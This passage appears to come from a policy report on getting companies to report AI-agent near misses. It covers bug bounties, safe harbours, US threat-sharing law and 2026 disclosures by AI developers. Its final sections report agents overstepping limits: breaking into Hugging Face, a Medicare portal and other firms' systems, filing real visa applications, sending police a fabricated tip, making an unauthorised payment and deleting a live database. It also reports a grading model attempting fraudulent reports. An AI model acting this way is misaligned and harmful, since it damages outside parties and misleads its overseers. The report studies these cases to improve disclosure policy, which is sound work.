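CISA's Binding Operational Directive 20-01, issued in September 2020, required most US federal civilian agencies to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, but it did not require them to pay for reports. By the end of 2022, 40 agency programmes had joined CISA's shared platform and received 4,091 reports, of which 1,330 were valid, according to SC Magazine. The agencies had fixed about 85% of the valid flaws, in 38 days on average.

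Cybersecurity Dive (2024) reported that the platform handled more than 7,000 reports in 2023 and that agencies fixed 872 flaws, 78% more than in the previous year. Members of the public were evidently willing to report government flaws once they had somewhere to send them. Bugcrowd, which operates the platform, says participating agencies received an average of 155 more reports than other agencies. This comparison is weak, because larger agencies or those with more public websites may have been more likely to join. There is also no good count of reports from before the directive, when many agencies had no channel for receiving them.

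About a third of the reports up to the end of 2022 were valid, compared with only 15% in 2023. The two counts may be based on slightly different rules, but the agencies clearly spent much of their time on invalid reports.

### The curl flood

curl ran a bug bounty from April 2019 to January 2026. It paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, and for years somewhat over 15% of the reports were genuine. In 2025 that share fell below 5%, as people sent in convincing nonsense written by AI. Stenberg wrote that the reports took a "serious mental toll" and could take a long time to disprove. The project stopped paying at the end of January, to remove the incentive for made-up claims.

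By April, curl was receiving reports about twice as fast as in 2025, but 15% to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg (2026) in *High-Quality Chaos*. Almost all showed signs of AI use. When someone asked what curl had changed, Stenberg replied under his username, bagder (2026), that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". AI had become better at finding flaws. Curl's experience shows that people will send plenty of good reports without payment when flaws are easy to find, but the effect of ending the bounty can't be separated from that of better tools.

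A simple calculation shows why the share of valid reports matters so much. If checking a report costs c and a share v of reports are valid, the average cost of finding a useful one is

**c / v**

Suppose a team receives 200 reports a year and spends three hours on each at $100 an hour. The two validity rates are close to curl's, and the other numbers are invented.

| | 15% valid | 5% valid |
|---|---|---|
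| Cost of checking 200 reports | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Useful reports | 30 | 10 |
| Checking cost per useful report | $2,000 | $6,000 |

Both figures are far above the $367 median bounty in Sridhar and Ng's data. In this example, the company would save more by halving the time it spends on each report than by abolishing the bounty.

Better reports don't necessarily mean less work. If the team receives 400 reports and 15% of them are valid, each useful report still costs $2,000 to find, but the total cost doubles to $120,000 and the team has 60 flaws to fix. Stenberg described this problem later in the spring, when curl was getting more than one report a day. For each real flaw, the team has to write a patch, work out when the flaw first appeared, and write a public advisory. His wife had begun to worry about his working hours, and the July break followed.

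Other programmes have had similar trouble. Submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026, and most were false or low-quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, paused its bounty in April. Engineers at Sophos spent part of a weekend on a vivid report that turned out to be entirely fabricated.

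The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid researchers more than $1.5 million since 2012 for finding flaws in widely shared software, also stopped taking submissions. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes its explanation that AI had upset the balance between finding flaws and fixing them. Until then, 80% of its payouts had gone to people who found flaws and 20% to supporting repairs. Node.js, a popular system for running JavaScript, had relied on the program's money for its own bounty, which ended as a result of the pause.

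A near-miss scheme for agents would probably get fewer reports from strangers, because the reporters would be companies with reputations to protect. But companies could still pad their reports with trivial events, as some may have done under EPA's policy, and AI could make each report look thorough. Reports could also be harder to check, because an agent may behave differently when the task is repeated, so the checker would need the original logs. With curl, anyone who has the right version can test whether a reported flaw exists.

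### Filters and what they do to newcomers

curl tried several cheap remedies before it ended the bounty. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI. People admitted it for three or four reports and then stopped. Banned users could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only somewhat. Bugcrowd argues against banning AI-assisted reports, because software cannot reliably detect them and some of the best research now uses AI. A ban would also hit honest newcomers whose writing merely sounds like a machine's.

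Reputation scores are more effective, but hard on beginners. HackerOne's "Signal" score rises when a researcher's reports prove valid. After receiving over 30 reports in a month around the new year, Node.js began requiring a score of at least 1.0. *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) initially let new researchers send a limited number of reports without a score. In February, Node.js ended this exception and told them to contact its security team through a chat service instead. Honest beginners can still report flaws this way, but it takes more effort, and they first have to find out that the option exists.

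This is a drawback, because newcomers found a larger share of the flaws in Google's software after the company raised its rewards. Wang and colleagues also found that most new researchers never find a genuine flaw, so programmes have some reason to be wary of them. But all newcomers start with the same score, so a programme can't use it to tell the good ones from the bad.

Private programmes accept reports only from researchers they invite, so a newcomer without an invitation can't report to one at all. Most programmes on HackerOne were private when HackerOne last published figures. Sridhar and Ng report that public programmes attract 3.5 times as many researchers as private ones, but about ten times as many invalid reports.

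Requiring evidence lets programmes judge the report instead of the reporter. Sophos wants clear steps to reproduce a flaw, along with logs and the affected versions, and suggests that programmes could automatically test a claim on a clean copy of the product before anyone reads the report. A talented beginner can pass this test on a first attempt, but someone who spots a problem by accident may lack the skill to demonstrate it. Proving that an attack works can also mean going further into a company's systems, when programmes have traditionally asked researchers to stop early to protect customers' data. Sophos acknowledges this conflict and would give trusted researchers controlled ways to prove more, which again favours people with a track record.

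Limiting submissions is a gentler option. A cap of five reports a month would hardly affect someone who sends one careful report in that time, but it would restrict someone running an automated scanner. The cap only works if it is hard to open extra accounts.

Charging a fee to submit a report would make fabricated reports less profitable. If a fabricated report has a 1% chance of earning a $500 bounty, sending it is worth $5 on average, and writing it with AI costs almost nothing. With a $10 deposit, refunded for valid reports, the sender would expect to lose money, while a researcher who is right 15% of the time would still expect to come out well ahead. Stenberg rejected the idea for curl because international payments and refunds create work, and because a fee would keep out some people with genuine findings. A fee would be hardest on students and researchers in poor countries.

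Any filter trades off saved work against missed flaws. In the table's 5% case, suppose a filter removes 80% of the 190 invalid reports and also 2 of the 10 valid ones. The team then checks 46 reports for $13,800 and finds 8 flaws, at $1,725 each. The filter saves $46,200 but misses two flaws, so it saves money overall only if a missed flaw costs less than $23,100 on average. Missing two reports might be acceptable if they describe minor bugs, but not if one describes an agent that nearly deleted a hospital's records.

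In a near-miss scheme, a reputation score would favour large companies that report often over small deployers making their first report, even if the large companies' reports were uninformative. Asking for evidence seems fairer, although a small company may not have kept the logs to provide it.

### Flaw reports and safe harbours for AI

Researchers who test AI models risk losing their accounts as well as being sued. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who expose flaws. They said Congress had encouraged protection for security research but not yet for AI safety research, which also covers problems that may not be security flaws in the traditional sense, such as a model giving dangerous advice.

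Longpre and others followed this in 2025 with a paper on flaw disclosure for general-purpose AI, where they found that reporting was neither streamlined nor interoperable. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, from July 2025, recommends standard report forms, safe harbours for good-faith testers and coordination centres that would pass each report to everyone it affects. For instance, Meta could subscribe to reports tagged with the name of a Llama model, and a government agency could subscribe to reports about cybersecurity. Sharing reports matters because the same trick often works on several companies' models.

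Part of this existed in working form by June 2026. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and drew on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only 3 of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and there was little evidence that developers published reports or shared them with competitors.

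Their own system, also called FLARE-AI, asks for six to 30 pieces of information. A reporter can download the report without the system storing it, or send it to several developers, agencies and databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to develop the system, and several organisations have committed to receiving its reports. The researchers have tried prototypes with people who had found real flaws, but have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

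Legal protection has advanced separately. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but CyberScoop quotes a warning that the policy may not cover all AI research. In January 2026 HackerOne launched a standard safe harbour for AI testing (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, and to support researchers if a third party makes a claim over authorised work. They can display a banner on their HackerOne profile, which gives them a little public credit for offering protection.

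A company that makes such a promise still can't waive the criminal law, which may make it illegal to possess evidence that an image model produces child sexual abuse material. FLARE-AI therefore directs people with such evidence to the proper authorities instead of accepting their reports.

FLARE-AI accepts reports of hazards, defined as conditions that may lead to an incident, so an engineer at the payroll company could use it to describe the blocked deletion. But the safe harbours protect researchers from the companies whose systems they test. The payroll company is more worried about its clients and regulators, and neither HackerOne's promise nor an AI developer's would bind them. Limiting their claims would take legislation, such as the protection Congress gave in 2015 to companies that share data on cyber threats.

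## Cyber threat sharing: liability protection for companies that inform the government

If a bank notices a computer abroad trying thousands of passwords on its website, other banks could block that computer if they knew its address. But the bank's lawyers may object that the logs contain customers' data, or that sharing information with competitors could break antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was meant to remove these worries. It encourages companies to share what happened on their own systems, so it is closer to a near-miss scheme than a bug bounty is.

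### What the Act protects

The Act is Title I of the *Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (U.S. Congress, 2015) and protects two kinds of information. A "cyber threat indicator" is information needed to describe or identify, for example, a way around a security control, a security vulnerability or the harm an incident caused. A "defensive measure" is something that detects or counters a threat, such as a rule that blocks an attacker's address. A company may share both kinds with other companies or the federal government, after removing any personal information it knows is not directly related to a threat.

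A company that follows the rules gets several protections:

- Courts must dismiss lawsuits over the act of sharing.
- Companies don't break antitrust law by exchanging the information for cybersecurity purposes.
- Government agencies may not release it under federal or state public records laws.
- Federal, state and local regulators may not use it against a company's lawful activities, though it can inform new cybersecurity rules.
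- The information keeps any trade secret protection or legal privilege it already had.

To be protected from lawsuits, a company that sends information to the federal government generally has to use a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security. It can also speak directly to its own federal regulator about a threat.

If a hacker steals customers' data from the bank and the bank tells the government how, the customers can't sue the bank for telling the government, but they can still sue it over the theft. Unlike the law for hospitals, the Act creates no new privilege, so the customers' lawyers may be able to obtain the bank's copy of what it sent. In the reporting inequality, the Act lowers the part of R that comes from sending a report but leaves most of the part that comes from the event itself.

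The limit on regulators also has a gap. It mainly covers lawful activities, so a company that reveals its own violation can't rely on it, whereas the FAA and EPA programmes exist to handle such disclosures.

The Act does not raise b, the benefit a company gets from being credited for reporting. Congress gave agencies no power to make grants or contracts depend on sharing, or to withhold the government's indicators from companies that contribute none, so a company can receive others' warnings without sharing its own.

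### In force until 11 December 2026

Congress originally set the Act to expire on 30 September 2025. Press accounts differ on what happened next. *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026) reports a lapse in 2025, while *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that Congress let the protections lapse in January after a brief reinstatement. Both may be right, since the protections could have lapsed twice.

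A short-term funding law moved the Act's expiry date to 11 December 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026) identifies the law as Public Law 119-103, approved on 2 September. The Act was therefore still in force on 8 December, and reporters were treating its renewal as an open question.

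If the Act expires, companies remain protected for information they shared before the expiry date. But the extensions have been short, so a company deciding whether to pay for an automated link to the government can't be sure that the law will protect what it sends next month.

### Did protection produce sharing?

The government's main tool for this is Automated Indicator Sharing, which the Department of Homeland Security set up the year after the Act passed. Participants exchange machine-readable data, such as the internet addresses that attackers use, through a system that CISA runs.

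The programme grew at first. During 2019 and 2020, CISA reported 13% more participants from outside the federal government and over 15% more from inside it, according to the department's inspector general, DHS OIG (2022). The quality of the information improved little. DHS OIG (2020) had already recommended getting participants to share more, which suggests that many mostly received information rather than sharing it.

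The number of participants then fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, a drop of 56%, and the number of indicators shared fell by 93%, The Record reported from the inspector general's 2024 review. The inspector general blamed the loss of participants partly on CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that supply data. The number of indicators fell mainly because "a key federal agency stopped sharing" over security concerns about moving information from its own system, according to the finding quoted by The Washington Times (2024). CISA attributed the drop in indicators only partly to that agency, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*.

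The number of indicators shared recovered from about 1 million in 2023 to over 10 million in 2024. But one private company supplied 89% of the indicators in the programme's public collection and 83% of those in its federal collection, according to the inspector general's findings in HSToday's *OIG*. If either share applied to the whole total, everyone else contributed between 1.1 and 1.7 million indicators, not much more than the total for the year before. By then, the number of users had fallen 65% from its 2020 peak.

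The Act's protections were in force throughout these years, but sharing still fell by 93% and then rose tenfold. Protection therefore wasn't enough to keep companies in the programme, and it can't explain these changes. One agency's worries about data transfer and one company's enthusiasm seem to have mattered much more.

Liability protection could still be necessary. In November 2026, a coalition of 35 industry groups pressed Congress to extend the law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). The groups, which include banks and utilities, want the protections to last through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Their warning that threat sharing could suffer is a forecast, and the companies making it have an interest in keeping the law's protection.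 But they also know better than anyone what their own lawyers would say if the law expired.

The inspector general's figures don't refute them, because Automated Indicator Sharing is only one channel. The Act also protects a bank that telephones another bank about a threat, and a company could leave the government's programme while sharing more elsewhere. A separate review by the inspectors general of the intelligence agencies and six departments found that sharing under the Act had been adequate but that barriers remained, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq.

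The lapses in the law would be better evidence of whether the protections matter than either side's argument. If they do matter, companies should have shared less while the law was out of force and more after Congress restored it. A researcher would need monthly figures from several channels and would have to account for companies that kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the law soon.

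Even a clear result might not apply to near misses. An attacker's internet address reveals almost nothing about the company that shares it, and software can send it automatically, so c and R are both small. A report that the payroll company's agent tried to delete live records would reveal the company's own weakness. If legal protection couldn't keep organisations sending internet addresses, it probably won't get them to send something much more embarrassing. But companies would also value protection more for embarrassing reports, if it actually covered them.

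### The White House memorandum

In October 2026 the White House demanded immediate disclosure from AI companies. By 12 November, President Trump's AI task force was discussing how to encourage reports instead. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reported that members talked about letting operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. They adopted no rule. They also discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents. Such standards would be more relevant to agent near misses but would leave out most deployers.

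Then, in a memorandum on 7 December, the White House told regulatory agencies to review their cybersecurity policies immediately and take lawful steps to "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing" (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Stan, citing Bloomberg, writes that this includes incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, and that agencies should propose ways to ease the liability that reporting can bring. Companies must still fix the vulnerabilities they report and strengthen their defences, which the 2015 Act does not require.

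The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information* (2026) describes the memorandum as a temporary fix in case Congress doesn't renew the Act, while 정 says it is meant to widen the Act's protection. The memorandum could do some of both, but it can't replace the Act. A president can tell agencies how to use their enforcement powers, but a memorandum can't stop a customer from suing or a state attorney general from investigating. A note on LexBlog about an earlier cybersecurity order similarly said that the executive branch lacks the legal authority to indemnify companies. So a company that "could be shielded from legal exposure", as press accounts put it, would be protected mostly from federal regulators.

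Even that protection depends on what each agency does. One regulator might promise not to fine companies for anything they report within a week, while another might only publish guidance that encourages reporting. Until its regulator sets terms, a company doesn't know which penalties it would escape, whether a late report counts, or who decides whether the problem has been fixed. The Southwest case suggests that the last question deserves some thought.

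The 12 months are also ambiguous. Stan describes a year in which agencies encourage sharing, while 정 describes a deadline for agencies to prepare their measures. If it is a deadline, a company might wait most of a year for any protection. If the leniency lasts only a year, a company would want to know whether an agency could later use a report filed in the eleventh month, and a cautious lawyer would advise it to wait for a written answer.

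### Would an agent near miss be covered?

Congress wrote the 2015 Act with attackers in mind, but its definition of a "cybersecurity threat" has no requirement about who is behind the threat. The definition covers an action on or through an information system that may result in an "unauthorized effort" to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of that system or its data. A company could argue that its own agent's action qualifies. That argument is much stronger for some events than for others, as the earlier payroll examples show.

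| Event | Under the federal agencies' definitions | Under the 2015 Act |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misplaces a decimal point, and a spending limit blocks the payment | Probably a control near miss | Probably not covered |
| A fraudster's hidden instruction makes the agent attempt the payment | Not primarily a control event, because an attacker directed it | Covered |
| The agent tries to delete live records but lacks permission | Probably a control near miss | Arguable |
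| The agent finds and uses a colleague's password | Control incident | Probably covered, at least for how it got in |

The Act best fits events caused by an attacker. The decimal-point error is the hardest to fit, because the company had authorised the agent to pay bills and an incorrect payment doesn't obviously threaten the security of a computer system.

The attempted deletion is harder to classify. The Act's definition of an indicator includes "anomalous activity" that appears to reveal a security vulnerability, and its definition of a vulnerability includes a flaw in a procedure. If the company forgot to restrict the agent's access to a backup, that could well qualify. But an agent's tendency to confuse test databases with live ones may be a reliability problem rather than a security one. A company unsure which problem it has would be relying on its lawyers' guess about how a court would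 read the 2015 law.

The Act may also protect only part of a report, because it covers information necessary to describe or identify the threat or vulnerability. That would probably include the agent's route to the database, but it might not include the company's analysis of why its managers ignored two earlier warnings, even though other deployers could learn more from that analysis. The company would also have to remove unrelated personal information from its logs, which is a lot of work for a payroll business. Because the Act leaves contracts in place, a confidentiality clause with a client could still be an obstacle.

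After the most serious events, a company that shares information under the Act could still be sued or prosecuted. In the OpenAI test that went wrong in July 2026, the models compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For Hugging Face this was an intrusion, which is what the Act is for. OpenAI could probably share the method its models used, but the Act wouldn't stop Hugging Face from suing over the damage. The bar on regulators might not help OpenAI either, if breaking into another company's systems was unlawful. The Act also lets the government use what companies share to investigate and prosecute certain crimes, including computer fraud. A developer or deployer whose agent nearly broke into somebody else's systems would therefore have good reason to get legal advice before telling the government.

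Suppose, using invented figures, that the payroll company's $400,000 expected loss from reporting consists of $150,000 from departing customers, $130,000 from later lawsuits that use the report as evidence, $100,000 from regulators, and $20,000 from claims over the sharing itself. If the Act covered the report, it would remove at most the last two amounts, leaving $280,000. The memorandum could remove only the federal regulators' share of the $100,000. The company reports only if the expected loss falls below $250,000, so it would not report in either case. A heavily regulated company might decide differently. If regulators accounted for $200,000 of the total and lawsuits using the report for only $30,000, the Act would reduce the loss to $180,000 and the company would report.

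Agencies could fix part of this with little effort while they are rewriting their policies. A regulator could state that its leniency covers events in which a company's own agent almost breached its limits, whether or not an attacker was involved, and that it will honour the promise after the 12 months end. That would help banks, hospitals and power companies, which have federal regulators, more than it would help the payroll company.

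## What AI companies disclosed in 2026, and when

In the second half of 2026, several AI companies published accounts of their own agents misbehaving. Few laws required them to, and the 2015 Act offered them little protection. Some disclosed within days, others only after a government or a journalist had found out. These disclosures are the best evidence so far on whether concern for reputation gets AI companies to report. Most involve agents that a developer was training or testing, so the developer was also the deployer.

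### The main cases

In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Anthropic has disclosed several incidents involving its models. During tests with an outside firm, its models compromised real systems belonging to three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), and the company later found a fourth case. Another model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the real US State Department website when it was supposed to practise on a copy of the form. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder.

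Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. A Meta model also hacked a company during a test, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026).

In the table, a dash means that the detail is unclear.

| Case | Event | Company detected it | Affected party told | Public | What prompted publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
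| OpenAI, Hugging Face | From 11 July | 19 July | By 21 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face had announced an attack by an unknown party's AI agent |
| OpenAI, Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September | The Australian government announced it |
| Anthropic, three test incidents | By July | Late July | By September | 30 July | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure |
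| Anthropic, fourth test incident | January | August | By September | September | Anthropic was gathering records for outside investigators |
| Anthropic, visa applications | May and August | By October | By October | October | Anthropic's own report |
| Anthropic, police tip | July | Late September | Early October | October | Anthropic's own report and a police statement |
| Google, three companies | About July | — | — | September | *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment |
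| Meta, one company | — | — | — | August | — |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) takes the Medicare dates from emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament.

All eight cases were incidents, because in each an agent acted on a real outside system. Anthropic's test incidents are the most debatable under the federal definition. Anthropic had asked the models to break into practice targets, but they reached real ones after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the testing firm, Irregular. The visa applications are a clearer case. Hoefer thinks they look a lot like a control incident, even though the State Department processed none of them.

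### The near misses behind the incidents

A few near misses became public, but mostly as details in accounts of incidents. On the morning of the Medicare hack, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. If it had stopped there, the institute might have had some odd requests in its logs, but the public would probably not have heard about the attempt.

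OpenAI also had a warning before the Hugging Face incident. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using the internet when it wasn't supposed to. Under a harm-based definition, this was at most a near miss if it hurt nobody outside the company, though the federal agencies might well call it an incident. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't grasp the significance of the team's discovery. OpenAI fixed the faults it had found and resumed testing, and within a week its agents broke into Hugging Face.

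This is a good argument for taking near misses seriously, but a public reporting scheme might not have helped, because the information only had to get from one part of OpenAI to another.

### OpenAI's list of cases

The closest thing to a voluntary near-miss register is a public list that OpenAI started after researchers publicised an incident involving its agents. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written to outside websites, including roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It promised to publish rules for reporting such behaviour, and did so on 16 September in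 *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six cases.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the list had grown to 19 cases by 16 October. The earliest was from January. Most were from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one case, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, a model made an unauthorised payment from somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June, and OpenAI didn't discover it until September.

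The most recent case is from 6 October, so OpenAI published it within ten days. An AI model that the company uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. This may have been a near miss, depending on how far the attempt got. The list can include such events because it covers misalignment even when nobody was harmed. Misalignment here means that a model ignored instructions or did something its developer had not authorised and would not have wanted.

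OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing these events, since outsiders might never have traced a few of them to the company. But OpenAI chooses which cases to publish. It found the Medicare hack in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so outsiders can't tell from 19 published cases how often its agents misbehave or what it found but left out.

### Slow to notice and slow to tell

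Companies that disclosed months-old events drew complaints about delay, but it matters where the delay occurred. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the Medicare hack, then at least another 29 days to tell the government. It emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message about 36 hours later. Delays within the government meant that the prime minister's office did not hear about the hack until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

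By contrast, most of the delay in reporting the false murder tip came before Anthropic noticed it. US authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October.

A company can easily send an email sooner, but if people also blame it for every old event it finds by searching its logs, it has a reason not to search. The FAA's 24-hour limit avoids this problem because it runs from detection, however old the violation is. Searching can also be expensive. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) links to the site's earlier report that OpenAI puts the cost of reviewing its agents' activity at over $500,000 a day.

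The affected parties don't always want publicity. Anthropic withheld the names of the agencies in its October report because some of them asked it to, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Australian government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare hack before they were ready. When a company wants to keep an incident quiet, the affected party may therefore also want to delay disclosure.

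### Why silence ought to look bad

According to one economic theory, reputation should be enough to make companies disclose. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981 about sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of what they sell.

In a hypothetical market, five suppliers of AI agents had 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 serious failures last year. Each can prove its own number, and customers prefer suppliers with fewer failures. If all five stay silent, customers assume each had the average, which is 2. The suppliers with 0 and 1 failures look better if they publish, so they do. The three silent suppliers now average 3, so the one with 2 failures publishes as well. The remaining two average 3.5, so the supplier with 3 failures also publishes. Only the supplier with 4 failures is still silent, and customers can infer its number.

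Companies that deploy agents would report without any safe harbour if this argument applied to them, but it requires customers to know that each supplier has a number to disclose. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that companies can hide bad news when outsiders aren't sure the companies have any news.

Suppose that 50 of 100 deployers have a serious weakness in their agents, but only 20 of the 100 have searched their logs. Ten of those find the weakness and stay silent, while the ten with clean results announce them. Of the 90 silent companies, 50 have the weakness, or 56%. Customers would have assumed 50% anyway, so a company that found the weakness can stay silent without raising much suspicion, because most silent companies never searched. If 90 deployers had searched instead, the 45 with clean results would announce them, and 50 of the 55 silent companies, or 91%, would have the weakness, so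 customers would have almost as much reason to distrust a silent company as one that admitted the weakness.

Agent near misses are much more like the first case. The payroll company's clients don't know whether its agent ever tried to delete their records or whether anyone at the company checked.

The theory also assumes that companies can keep quiet but can't lie, because somebody would catch and punish them. In October, Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems, Bot Mutiny reports. The theory predicts that a company with good news will disclose it, and a false statement to parliament can bring penalties. But an honest company can also be wrong. Anthropic says that its July scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts missed a set of relevant ones, which contained the fourth test incident.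 If the payroll company announced that it had had no near misses, nobody without access to its logs could contradict it.

### How well the theory fits

Anthropic began its July search after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It published the results nine days after that admission. Dye's version of the theory explains this well. After OpenAI's admission, outsiders had reason to suspect that any company running similar tests had something to disclose, so silence became riskier. But the admission may simply have prompted Anthropic to check its own records, as may have happened with the telecommunications companies that came forward after GTE.

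Other cases fit less well. After OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face attack in July, people had good reason to wonder what else its agents had done, yet it did not disclose the wiki episode until outside researchers found it. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public about the Gemini incident, and did so only because a newspaper asked. Neither company seems to have thought that silence was doing it much harm.

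The record fits better with the view that companies disclose incidents mostly when they expect somebody to find out. Before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face had announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI came forward the day after it connected the attack to its own models. By then, q in the reporting inequality was already high, as it was for the listed companies that disclosed cyber-attacks investors half suspected.

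Anthropic's report of its visa applications is the best evidence that companies sometimes disclose incidents they might have kept hidden. The State Department had not processed the applications and might never have linked them to Anthropic, but Anthropic reported them anyway. It may simply have thought this was right, or it may have expected that, after a summer of revelations, the public would be especially angry with a company that concealed another incident.

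### What happened to the companies that disclosed

OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR and Redwood published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report. Anthropic found its fourth test incident while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Outside scrutiny can therefore lead a company to find more incidents to disclose, which benefits everyone else but may discourage the company from inviting scrutiny.

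GovAI says the voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because of their limited scope. OpenAI also locked away the model that had driven the attack and delayed some of its most advanced training runs.

OpenAI first announced the incident two days after its security team detected the activity. OpenAI (2026) called the findings preliminary and promised a technical report. A week later it added that its models had also used accounts on four other services during the incident. By then, Fortune (2026) had reported that AI executives were demanding more detail and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions.

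The reaction in Australia was harsher. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's response. The government set up a taskforce, and the affair strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and again on 6 October, when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before the parliamentary inquiry. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (Pearlman, 2026) pointed out that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was absent.

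In the United States, Anthropic's October report prompted the White House to demand immediate disclosure. In Europe, OpenAI had notified the AI Office, the EU body that oversees the most powerful models, about the Hugging Face incident. The office judged the notice insufficient and began looking into it, according to Fischer and Presta. On 4 December, according to Reuters, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month.

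OpenAI and Anthropic have published a great deal about their agents' misbehaviour, and they are the two companies that reportedly face formal investigations. Bloomberg's report did not name Google or Meta, whose models also entered real companies' systems. Anthropic itself told the Philadelphia police about the false tip and received a public rebuke. Other companies could easily conclude from this that candour gets punished, and a cautious lawyer would probably advise them to say less.

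However, much of the criticism was about lateness. The Philadelphia police complained about the two-month delay, and OpenAI conceded that it should have sent Australia its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Hugging Face heard from OpenAI much sooner and was much friendlier, even though the Hugging Face attack was more serious than the Medicare case, in which OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, and thanked the company for its collaboration. But his thanks appeared in OpenAI's own announcement, and a technology company may be more forgiving than a government.

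Late disclosure seems to explain most of the criticism, but not the EU inquiry into OpenAI, which disclosed the Hugging Face attack within two days of detecting it. The inquiry may be reasonable, since a regulator shouldn't ignore a serious attack just because the company responsible disclosed it quickly. But a company deciding whether to disclose would see that acting quickly had not prevented an inquiry, and would raise its estimate of R.

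### Hardly anything from ordinary deployers

These companies all train their own models. Most deployers, like the payroll company, use agents built on someone else's model. Public disclosures from such deployers appear to be very rare, and disclosures of near misses even rarer.

In one well-known exception, in July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin wrote on X that a coding agent had deleted a live database even though he had told it not to change anything. The agent came from Replit, which builds its product on other companies' models, and Replit's chief executive apologised publicly. Lemkin had little to lose by complaining, because the failure looked like his supplier's fault. The payroll company would have much more reason to keep quiet if its own engineer had given an agent the wrong permissions. Lemkin's case was also an incident rather than a near miss, since the agent did delete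 the data.

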